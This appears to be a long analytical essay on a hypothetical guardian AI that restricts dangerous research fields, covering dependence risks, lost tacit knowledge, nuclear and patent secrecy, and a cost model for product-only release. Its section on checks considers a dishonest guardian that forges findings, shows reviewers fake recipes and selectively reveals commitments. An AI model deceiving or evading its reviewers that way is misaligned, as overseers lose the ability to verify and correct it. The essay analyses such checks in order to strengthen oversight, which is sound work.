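On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. By Microsoft's estimate, that was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to organizations that provide essential services.

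The fault was a small mismatch between CrowdStrike's software, which supplied 20 values, and a set of rules that expected 21. When a new rule required the 21st value, the software read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted anything as the 21st value.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing could not download the fix. Technicians had to delete a file from many of them by hand, which was possible because thousands of people outside CrowdStrike understood Windows well enough to follow the instructions. If a guardian's heart implants all failed on one day, doctors would have no comparable skills, and the guardian would have to reach every patient itself.

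Releasing each change in stages would limit this danger, as it does with new drugs, unless the fault stayed hidden until every implant was in place.

### Seeds that farmers could not save

In March 1998 the seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seed. The company would soak its seeds in an antibiotic before selling them. The antibiotic would make the seeds produce an enzyme that cut out a piece of DNA, which would free a toxin gene to act late in the next generation's development. The farmer's crop would grow normally, but its seeds would not sprout, so the farmer would have to buy more every year.

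Opponents called this "Terminator" technology. Monsanto, which had been trying to buy the company, promised in 1999 not to sell such seeds. In 2000 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against field trials and commercial use until there was better evidence about the risks. They reaffirmed this moratorium in 2006, and nobody has brought the seeds to market.

A guardian would have a better reason than profit to make its plants sterile, because a sterile plant can't spread through the countryside and a thief can't grow more from it. But sterility would also give the guardian power over everyone who ate the crop, much as leases and remote disabling would.

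For ordinary food crops, dependence on the guardian seems more dangerous than misuse. An attacker would gain little from a slightly better wheat, but a country that could not replant it might starve within a year of the guardian's failure. The guardian could reasonably sell fertile seed for harmless crops and sterile seed only for plants that would be dangerous in the wild.

### The warhead material that was too pure

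People can also lose a technology they once knew how to make. Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The plant that made Fogbank closed, and contractors later dismantled the plant. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began planning to make more Fogbank for the W76 warhead.

*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late. The problems cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production and $23 million to develop a substitute. NNSA had warned in its review of an earlier refurbishment that assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" are often wrong.

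In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having lost the recipe but agreed that the loss of experienced staff had complicated the work.

Both accounts may be partly right, because a recipe can leave out something that nobody knew was important. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts an explanation from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Staff there and elsewhere reconstructed the process from old records, but it produced a purer material than before. The warheads needed the old level of impurity, so the staff had to change the process to reproduce it.

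A guardian would understand its own processes better than the makers of Fogbank did. But it would still have to write instructions, perhaps a century in advance, for people whose equipment and materials it could not fully predict.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills, such as riding a bicycle, that people have but can't fully put into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that if the people with such skills die without training successors, others can recover the skills only by a process much like the original invention.

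Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. Less than three years after it was first planned, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

Britain's experience is closer to what people would face in trying to follow a guardian's instructions. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war some of them wrote a manual for the bomb from memory. Britain still took five years to build one, compared with three for the original. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the team could not stop its explosive blocks from shrinking unevenly and had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape.

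The dates don't show how long the skills alone took to recover, because much of the time went into producing plutonium and Britain had fewer resources than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said new colleagues needed about five years to become useful. Many of those designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress that written knowledge and computers were not enough. Still, the British case is good evidence that even experts with a manual may have much left to learn.

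Unlike a person's skills, a guardian's could be copied exactly, even those it could not explain, because they would be stored in its software. People could keep a copy to preserve these skills without learning them, but theft of the copy would be as dangerous as theft of the guardian itself.

### Did Tasmania lose its tools?

Skills may decay even while people are practicing them. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argues that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer and disappeared from the archaeological record roughly 3,000 years ago.

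In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A large group is more likely to include someone who improves on the original. The average skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, *α* measures how much skill copying tends to lose, *β* measures how much the copies vary, and *ε* is a constant of about 0.577. A skill holds steady when

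*N* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

A simple skill might have an *α*/*β* of 5, in which case about 83 people are enough to maintain it. A skill with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. A shrinking group can therefore lose its difficult techniques while keeping its simple ones.

The biggest dispute is about whom people copy. Vaesen and three colleagues (2016) pointed out that population size stops mattering if people learn only from their parents or follow the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue in a reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that people do copy the successful at least some of the time, and that this is enough for the model to work. They cite laboratory experiments in which group size affected how much skill people accumulated.

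Other evidence is less favorable. In an experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. The planes flew farther over the generations only when people saw one design, perhaps because several were too much to remember. The same article cites a review that denies any general decline in Tasmania, where people went on making stone tools, clothes and canoes. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions another objection, that some small populations maintain very complex technologies.

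The model therefore may or may not describe Tasmania well, but a restricted field is a much simpler case, because nobody would practice it and no skill would be left to decay. Henrich's argument matters more for neighboring fields that stay open. If closing virus engineering reduced the number of people who could handle dangerous cultures from 10,000 to 500, the hardest techniques might slowly disappear, although books and videos would make them easier to copy than a bone tool.

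### Starting again without teachers

If the guardian stopped, people would know which cures were possible and could study the remaining products, which are advantages that the pioneers of an ordinary science don't have. But they would have no teachers. China took about nine years to build an atomic bomb, even though the Soviet Union had helped train thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. If a field had become so advanced that only a superintelligence had ever understood it, people might need far longer to catch up, or might never do so.

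How much people suffered in the meantime would depend on the product. Patients who had received a one-time cure would stay well, and only new patients would go without. Patients who needed a daily drug would be in danger as soon as supplies ran out. Food would be the worst case, because populations grow to match what farmers can produce. By a common estimate, synthetic nitrogen fertilizer already supports nearly half of the world's population, and older methods could not feed everyone.

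If the guardian failed, it would also stop policing the fields it had restricted. Governments and desperate families would all want to reopen them at once. They would have better tools than before but no experience in handling the dangers. People would then face roughly the same risks that led them to want a guardian.

If the guardian failed or withdrew, people's loss of skill would protect them for a while. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament hard to reverse. The ignorance that kept hospitals from making the guardian's cures would also slow anyone trying to make a plague. But a crude plague may be easier to make than a safe cure, so people might regain the ability to make weapons first.

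### When nobody needs people

People may lose influence even if the guardian never fails. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions face less pressure to respond to what people want.

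After the Second World War, American atomic scientists campaigned against a bill that they feared would put atomic energy under military control, and Congress created a civilian commission instead. Legislators had reason to listen, since the country still needed these scientists. In a restricted field the guardian would do all the work, so nobody could object to its plans by refusing to help.

An aligned guardian would care about people whether or not it needed them, which is a strong reply to this worry. But people would have nothing to bargain with if its judgment were wrong or someone took control of it. Their governments might also become less responsive if the guardian's products made taxpayers and skilled workers less important.

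*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. If workers losing their jobs could interrupt that progress by striking or voting for limits, the loss of influence might stop partway. This objection is less reassuring once a guardian exists, because the guardian would not need further AI progress to keep its position.

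### Backups that spread the secret

Most ways of reducing dependence put more of the guardian's products or knowledge where other people can reach them:

| Remedy | Most useful against | New route for leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockpiles | A shutdown or leverage | More samples to steal and analyze |
| Products that users can maintain | A shutdown or leverage | Manuals and training that explain the product |
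| A second guardian | A shutdown, or the capture of one guardian | Another complete copy of the knowledge |
| Knowledge escrow | A permanent shutdown | The store and the people who guard it |
| Older technology kept in use | All four failures | None |

Stockpiles can cover a loss of supply, but only for as long as the product keeps. If a drug keeps for five years, a stockpile can't supply usable doses for ten. If the product turns out to be faulty, the stockpile will be too, unless it includes an earlier version.

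Users could maintain a product themselves if the guardian taught them how. This would work well for a water pump made of a secret alloy, because a mechanic can replace a seal without knowing how the alloy was made. It would work badly for an engineered virus, because repairing one takes skills close to those the guardian is trying to restrict.

A second guardian would make supply safer but theft more likely. If thieves have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of copying each guardian, their chance of getting at least one copy within 200 years rises from 18 per cent to about 33 per cent. The guardian could reduce this risk by giving its backup only the knowledge needed to keep making existing products. That backup could keep hospitals supplied but could not respond to a new disease or take over the policing.

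Knowledge escrow is the most direct way to let people recover. Companies already do something similar with software, when a supplier deposits its source code with a third party that will release it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. A guardian could divide its instructions among several trustees with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To require *k* trustees, it would pick random numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₖ₋₁ and hide the secret *S* in the formula

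*f*(*x*) = *S* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*^(*k*−1)

Each trustee would receive the value of *f* at a different point. With *k* = 2 the formula describes a straight line, so any two trustees could draw it and read off *S*, but one alone would learn nothing about *S*. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, so even the size of a value reveals nothing about *S*. No advance in code-breaking could recover *S* from fewer than *k* pieces, because they don't contain enough information to determine it.

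The guardian would have to balance the risk of theft against the risk of loss. Suppose nine trustees each hold one piece of the secret, and over a century each piece has a 10 per cent chance of being obtained by thieves and a 20 per cent chance of being lost, independently of the others. If any five pieces are enough to recover the secret, thieves have about a 0.09 per cent chance of getting it, and there is a 2 per cent chance that too few pieces survive. Requiring seven pieces would cut the risk of theft to about three in a million, but raise the risk of loss to 26 per cent.

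The trustees also could not check that the instructions worked without opening them. The Fogbank case suggests that this is a serious weakness. The guardian could let a small team test the instructions for one product by making it, but the team would then know the secret. An escrow might also tempt someone to disable the guardian, or fake its failure, to get the trustees to open the store. Storing the instructions for each product separately would limit the damage. If the guardian failed, the trustees could first release the recipe for a simple drug that thousands of people needed every day, and leave the general theory sealed.

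People can keep older technology in use as a backup without revealing anything about a restricted field, because they already understand that technology. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly in case GPS failed. Hospitals could likewise keep making and prescribing some older drugs after the guardian had supplied better ones. However, some patients would have to accept a less effective treatment, or companies would have to make drugs that few people wanted. This approach also wouldn't work for diseases that only the guardian can cure, since they have no older treatment to keep.

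## Who decides what must stay hidden, and who can check the decision?

The guardian AI would decide which knowledge is too dangerous to share, and anyone who wanted to check that decision would need the knowledge it was withholding. The consultants of 1946 wanted their Authority to stay better informed than anybody else so that it could keep revising which work counted as dangerous. But as such a body's lead in knowledge grows, fewer people can tell when it has judged wrongly.

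The guardian's products are easier to check than its decisions to withhold findings. Doctors can give a cure to patients and count the deaths without knowing how the cure works. But if the guardian hides a method for making a plague and no plague comes, people can't tell whether the secrecy prevented one or the method would never have worked.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* traces the history of American nuclear secrecy, described the same problem in an interview with D'Agostino (2021). Officials could satisfy a reasonable critic by explaining how a certain fact would help North Korea build better weapons, but the explanation would reveal the fact. He considers the problem "unsolvable" in that respect.

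### Secret from the moment of invention

American nuclear law has a rule that resembles a restricted field. Since 1946, information about nuclear weapons has been secret unless the government declassifies it. The legal definition, given in the Energy Department booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The rule applies no matter who produced the information, so a private citizen's idea for a bomb is "born secret". According to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), the government last classified privately generated information in 2001. Wellerstein thinks about three people wrote the clause.

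The rule is awkward to enforce. *H-bomb headaches* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission usually had "no comment" when outsiders speculated about weapons, because objecting would confirm that they had found a secret. The same words could also reveal more when they came from someone with access to secrets. In 1950 Scientific American printed an article on the hydrogen bomb by Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to weapons work. A month later the Commission made the magazine delete similar basic information from an article by Hans Bethe, who did secret weapons research. Readers could have taken Bethe's words as news of what Los Alamos had found.

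A guardian could not keep dangerous ideas hidden just by refusing to comment on them, because it would also have to stop forbidden research. A biologist whose experiment it shut down would learn that the idea was worth stopping.

The American patent office can make inventions in any field secret. It must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of an interested agency thinks that disclosure would harm national security, according to the Federal Register (2025). Nestor (2026) reports in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the list of subjects that trigger a review is secret. A 1971 version includes chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can appeal, but they may not know why officials chose their application, so they have little to argue against.

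At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Officials imposed 356 that year and lifted 40. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gives a more recent total of 6,543. From 2020 to 2024, officials lifted an average of about 16 of some 6,100 orders a year. At that rate, the average order would last about 380 years. Most of the orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for, whose owners may not mind the secrecy. Private inventors received about 15 orders a year.

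### How much of it needed hiding?

Official reviews have criticized excessive secrecy since at least 1956. Goitein (2023) described several of them to a Senate committee in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*. In 1970 a Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz thought classified scientific and technical information could usefully be reduced by perhaps 90 per cent. A naval report on shark attacks stayed secret until 1958, although newspapers had covered some of the attacks.

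The 90 per cent figure was a judgment rather than a count. A later audit sampled records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. It found that 24 per cent of the sampled withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and 12 per cent were questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006).

Goitein blames much of this on incentives. Officials who release something sensitive face harsh penalties, but nobody has ever faced serious consequences for needless secrecy. An aligned guardian would have no career to protect, but its choices would still be lopsided. Suppose that releasing a finding would save *b* lives but has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that kills *L* people. A guardian that simply counted expected deaths would withhold the finding if

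*pL* > *b*

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and the finding would save 1,000, the guardian should withhold the finding whenever *p*, the probability that releasing it causes the catastrophe, is above one in 8 million. Probabilities that small are very hard to estimate. Suppose the guardian withheld 10,000 such findings because each decision looked prudent, but the real probability for each was one in 80 million. On average, the secrecy would save 1 million lives and lose 10 million.

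Wellerstein sees a similar pattern in nuclear secrecy. For almost any single fact, the benefit of release is modest and the worst case is terrible, so waiting a few years to release it seems sensible. Together, these decisions to wait have produced an "incredibly swollen collection of secrets" that discourages public debate about nuclear policy.

Wrongly releasing something is harder to undo than wrongly hiding it. The guardian can release a hidden cure a year later, though too late for some patients, but it can't take back a recipe for a plague. In the 1950s even the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which strongly opposed secrecy, held back information about the hydrogen bomb that it could still publish later.

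Wellerstein's most charitable case for nuclear secrecy is that it makes a bomb slower or more expensive to build, which gives diplomats more time. He finds this reasonable but hard to prove, because building a bomb takes skills and a huge industry besides information. He contrasts bombs with computer viruses, where the written code is the finished weapon. A guardian AI would mostly restrict fields that are closer to computer viruses than to bombs, so secrecy would probably protect more there than it has in nuclear weapons.

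### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the American government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a journalist who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He had pieced the design together from encyclopedias, interviews and visits to weapons plants, hoping to show that secrecy was stifling debate.

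Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article. He acknowledged that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the right to free speech, but said that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". His reasoning was much like the calculation above, but without numbers.

The most important evidence was secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have required them to sign nondisclosure agreements. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they learned. The government had Bethe as a witness. The magazine had no expert with direct knowledge of weapon design until Ray Kidder, a designer at the Livermore weapons laboratory, unexpectedly came forward to dispute the government's claims. Even the experts' public statements were hard to check. *The United States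 vs. The Progressive* quotes an affidavit in which an expert says that a topic is in every textbook on thermodynamics or statistical mechanics, but censors had deleted its name.

The lawsuit also helped spread the secret. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's statements in court had tacitly confirmed Morland's design. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of a library at Los Alamos, which was there because someone had declassified it by mistake. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said in a recording from MPR (1979) that a Milwaukee reporter had researched an article on thermonuclear weapons in one week in public libraries. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, describing his own design. The government then dropped the case, and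 Morland's article appeared in November.

Publication seems to have done little harm. Wellerstein notes in *From classified to commonplace* that no new country developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. Building one still required fission bombs, materials and experienced staff. Judge Warren could not have known this outcome in advance, and his caution would seem much more justified if the article had described a virus that a small laboratory could make.

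### Why the line moves

The same fact can become more dangerous over time. Wellerstein gives the example of the bulky atomic bomb designs of the Second World War. In the 1990s they seemed too primitive to matter much, and officials worried more about compact hydrogen bombs for missiles. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the old designs looked more dangerous, because terrorists were more likely to succeed in building a crude bomb than an advanced one.

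A new discovery can have the same effect. Scientists published the genetic sequence of smallpox in the early 1990s, when nobody could build such a large virus from its sequence. The horsepox experiment later showed that it was possible, but by then it was too late to withdraw the smallpox sequence.

Small risks add up when many results are public. If 10,000 published results each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of becoming dangerous, about ten would do so within a century. The guardian could withhold harmless results that might become dangerous after another discovery, but this would make its decisions much harder to audit. An inspector who found that a secret was harmless today could not tell whether the guardian had made a mistake or was allowing for a discovery that might come in thirty years.

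If the guardian left no safety margin when deciding what to hide, it would sometimes have to withdraw knowledge that people already had. It could remove papers from libraries and forbid universities to teach them, but people would remember the contents, and some would keep copies.

Sometimes the guardian could withhold the second discovery instead. The smallpox sequence is public, for example, so the guardian might restrict the machines that build long pieces of DNA. But if the second discovery came from a field where people were free to work, the guardian would have to close part of that field too.

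Hidden knowledge can also become safer to release. A good vaccine might make an old secret about a virus harmless, but people would benefit from the knowledge only if somebody reconsidered the decision to hide it.

### Four possible checks

People could ask a guardian to accept several kinds of review. A guardian strong enough to close a field of research could ignore all of them, so the reviews are most useful when the guardian wants to find its own mistakes. Some could also expose a guardian that was only pretending to cooperate.

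| Check | If the guardian is mistaken | If the guardian is dishonest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared panel | Catches errors that its members can follow | Can miss forged or missing findings |
| Expiry date | Catches secrets that have become harmless | Fails if the guardian can renew them alone |
| Published commitment | Reveals old errors when opened | Catches altered records, but not lies told at the start |
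| Rival AI | Catches errors that the two AIs don't share | May expose forgeries, if it can test the evidence |

A panel of people with clearances can be an effective check on secrecy. In 2004 William Leonard, who oversaw American classification, told Congress that an appeals panel had at least partly overridden agencies in about 60 per cent of its cases. This suggests that reviewers with full access often disagree with the agency that wanted secrecy. The figure can't be used to estimate how many secrets are unnecessary, because people don't appeal at random.

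The guardian's panel would not have to read everything, which would limit leaks. If the guardian were withholding 1,000 findings and 10 per cent of them were harmless, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of those:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

But if only one finding was wrongly kept secret, the panel would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. The panel also could not safely test a recipe for a plague. It would have to judge the guardian's explanation instead, and a dishonest guardian could show it a fake recipe that looked dangerous.

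The panel would need more than technical experts. In the 1990s, American classification officials met historians and people who lived near weapons plants or downwind of nuclear tests. Wellerstein thinks such contact might make decisions feel less arbitrary, though it would not change the system quickly. A patient, for example, could say more than a virologist about the harm of hiding a finding, even though the virologist might be the best judge of its danger.

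Expiry dates force somebody to justify a secret again. Patent secrecy orders must be renewed every year in peacetime, but the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reports that most of them are. The patent office issued one patent in 2000 for a cipher device whose inventor had applied in 1936. Other classified records are supposed to become public automatically after 25 years, but Goitein says that agencies review them at length first, which creates a huge backlog. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory board, complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that some 9/11 Commission records are still secret, against the Commission's own wishes.

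A guardian would have no backlog and could reconsider every secret daily. It would notice when a new vaccine had made an old finding safe, but it would probably repeat any mistake in its own reasoning. Under a stricter rule, trustees would publish each secret unless the guardian persuaded them not to. But if the guardian broke down, it could not persuade anyone, and the trustees would publish the plague recipe. Sending expired secrets to the panel would be safer.

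Published commitments would let people check later what the guardian had known. The guardian would combine a finding *m* with a long random number *r* and publish a short coded fingerprint of the two:

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*)

Here *H* is a public formula that is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. When the finding became safe to release, the guardian would reveal *m* and *r*, and anyone could recalculate the fingerprint. Without the random number *r*, someone could guess the finding and test the guess against *c*.

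No fingerprint can be perfectly secure for both sides. If only one finding fits it, someone with unlimited computing power could identify that finding by trying every possibility. If several fit, a clever enough guardian might later reveal a different finding from its original one. People should probably prefer the first kind, because the guardian would be far better than they are at breaking codes. But the secret would then depend on a mathematical problem staying hard, and such problems can turn out to be easier than they looked, as the cryptographic findings of December 2026 showed.

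A fingerprint proves that the guardian held a finding on a certain date, but not that the finding was true or dangerous. A dishonest guardian could publish fingerprints of a thousand contradictory claims and reveal only the ones that made it look wise. To prevent this, people could number the fingerprints and require the guardian to eventually reveal the finding behind each one. The panel could also choose its sample from the numbered fingerprints, so the guardian could not swap an awkward finding for a better one, though it could still leave a finding off the list.

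A rival AI could argue for disclosure, as Kidder did for the magazine. It could read all the findings, look for flaws in the guardian's reasoning and check whether a supposed secret was already public. Wellerstein says people inside secrecy systems are poor at judging what outsiders know. In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Each would attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge might have to settle only one small point. In a restricted field that point could be dangerous, so the judge would need a clearance.

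The rival, like an AI that checks products, would help only where it did not share the guardian's mistakes, and thieves could target it too. It would also need to run its own experiments to expose a dishonest guardian, because a forged record might be consistent.

The rival might also wrongly persuade the judges to release dangerous findings. If the guardian had 1,000 such findings and this happened with 1 per cent of them, ten would become public. The judges can revisit a decision to keep a finding secret the following year, but they cannot undo publication, so a decision to publish should need the agreement of a second panel that has not heard the first debate.

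## When is releasing only products better than banning a field or opening it?

Before the guardian AI decides which findings to withhold, it has to decide what to do with the field as a whole. It could ban the research for everyone, itself included, or do the research alone and release only the products. It could also leave the field open and try to stop people from misusing what they learn. A small model helps compare these choices.

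### Weighing the three choices

The model uses six quantities:

- *B* is the practical benefit per year that people would get from an open field.
- *s*, as before, is the share of that benefit that the guardian can deliver as products.
- *L* is the loss if a catastrophe happens.
- *c* is the chance of a catastrophe per year, which differs between the three arrangements.
- *F* is the expected yearly cost of depending on the guardian, for example because supplies might stop.
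- *U* is the yearly cost of lost understanding, leaving out any practical benefit already counted in *B*.

Releasing products is better than a ban if

*sB* > (*c*(products) − *c*(ban)) × *L* + *F*

The cost of lost understanding doesn't appear here because people lose the understanding under a ban too. It does count against products in the comparison with an open field. Releasing products is better than openness if

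(*c*(open) − *c*(products)) × *L* > (1 − *s*)*B* + *F* + *U*

Here is an example with invented numbers. The loss, *L*, is 100,000, or a thousand years of the field's benefits.

| Per year | Ban | Products only | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Benefit | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | −10 | −30 | −1,000 |
| Dependence | 0 | −5 | 0 |
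| Lost understanding | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | −20 | 15 | −900 |

Releasing only products beats a ban by 60 to 25 and openness by 970 to 55. But the yearly chance of catastrophe with products only has to rise from 0.0003 to 0.00065 for the advantage over a ban to disappear. Nobody could measure a chance that small directly, so a guardian that underestimated leakage by a little more than half would unknowingly leave people worse off than a ban would.

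If the other numbers stay the same, product-only release is the best choice only when *L*, the size of the catastrophe, is between about 5,700 and 275,000. For smaller losses, people do better to accept the risk and keep the field open. For larger losses, a ban is better because the expected harm from even a little leakage outweighs the value of the products.

### How dangerous is an open field?

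The result also depends heavily on the invented 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe in an open field. The closest published comparison is *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, by the economist Matt Clancy (2023), which weighs the historical benefits of all science against the danger that it will soon let more people engineer deadly viruses. If there is no risk of ending civilization, the benefits are greater as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of the population per year, or some 12 million people today. Clancy argues that the best available forecasts of these deaths are substantially lower.

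Those forecasts come from a 2022 tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks. About half were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a good record of forecasting short-term questions. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by the end of 2100. The median expert gave a 10.25 per cent chance.

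Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to yearly chances of about 0.0005 and 0.0014. In the model, products still beat openness by 110 to 55 with the experts' figure as *c*(open), but openness wins by 55 to 20 with the superforecasters' figure. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters were judging the world as it is and a smaller disaster than Bostrom's "devastation". Still, it suggests that reasonable people could accept the model and disagree about whether to close biology at all.

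### When the loss has no limit

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If their value has no upper limit, neither does *L*, and the best arrangement is the one with the lowest chance of extinction, even if that chance is lower by only one in a trillion. The products, the dependence and the lost understanding would then make no difference to the choice.

Clancy finds that the answer for science as a whole also depends on this point. The experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, using the experts' figures, faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures.

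A ban releases nothing that could leak, but it also prevents the guardian from developing defenses, including against dangers that no scientist created. The tournament's forecasters thought a natural pathogen almost as likely as an engineered one to kill 1 per cent of humanity by 2100 (3.62 per cent for superforecasters and 8.14 per cent for experts). If the guardian's vaccines prevented more catastrophes than its leaks caused, *c*(products) would be lower than *c*(ban), and releasing products would be better than a ban even if the loss were unlimited.

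People can also put a limit on *L* so that tiny probabilities don't decide everything. That seems sensible, but the choice of limit would then decide many cases, and no experiment can show what it should be.

### Risks that change over time

The model treats each chance as constant, but economic growth can change it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which the risk of extinction rises as people consume more. It also discusses an earlier model in which people notice the rising risk and spend more on safety, which eventually lowers the risk. A guardian's products would make people richer, which could raise or lower the risk.

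Secrecy also weakens over time. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, quoted by Clancy, wrote that attempts to separate secret science from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade". He was describing a world without a guardian, so his figure is probably much too low here. But if leakage made *c*(products) grow by 10 per cent a year from 0.0003, releasing only products would lose its advantage over a ban in about eight years. A ban introduced then could not undo the earlier leaks.

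All three arrangements also assume that a competent guardian exists. If the real alternative is a world without one, the comparison has to include the risk of building it.

### Using a tool without holding the information

The guardian could also choose an arrangement between these three. With *L* at 100,000, each extra unit of yearly benefit justifies up to an extra one-in-100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. Raising *s* from 0.6 to 0.7 would justify up to an extra one-in-10,000 yearly chance, which is a third of the risk that product-only release already carries in the example.

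*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes one such arrangement for AI. A trained AI model is both a file that people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer that keeps the file on its own computers can let people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild it. The developer needs controls on what people may do with the system, and controls that stop them from modifying or copying it to escape those limits. The developer can also monitor use, treat different users differently, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

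Information does not allow this, because people can pass it on and nobody can take it back. Shevlane argues that partial disclosure works for facts, such as how many warheads a country has, but not for knowledge of how to do something, because there is "no sweet spot" at which users know enough for good purposes but too little for bad ones. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would write offensive things, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some people could not use it, while others found substitute code online and could use it however they liked.

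This is a good argument against publishing a recipe with one step missing. It is a weaker argument against coarse explanations, such as the leaflet's note to surgeons that a drug slows clotting, because that is a fact about what the product does.

A service could even support some research. Shevlane suggests that outside scientists could send a developer an automated analysis to run on its private model, and the developer would return the results. A biologist could send the guardian an experiment in the same way. This would be safer than Drexler's sealed laboratories, because the guardian could hold back a dangerous result, but it would also let the guardian choose what the biologist learned. Shevlane leaves open how much detail the results could contain before they helped someone rebuild the hidden system.

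One objection to structured access is that it gives the developer too much power. Shevlane replies that governments can regulate who gets access, and that publishing a system would not really share out power, because each person could use it but would have no say over how others did. This is a good reply for a company, which a government can regulate, but it is much less convincing for a guardian, because nobody could force it to follow the rules.

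### How AI companies decide who gets access

AI companies now restrict biology and cybersecurity work in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model is a less restricted version of the public Claude Fable 5.2 and is open only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who apply through separate verification programs. By default, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

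The restrictions hinder legitimate use most in biology. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these handovers by about 85 per cent, which mostly benefited students, patients and doctors. The company acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

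Better filters may not solve this, because some legitimate research looks the same as harmful research. To develop the blood pressure drug captopril, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic uses this example to show how hard it is to tell a drug developer from a poisoner by their questions. Vetting avoids part of the problem by checking who is asking.

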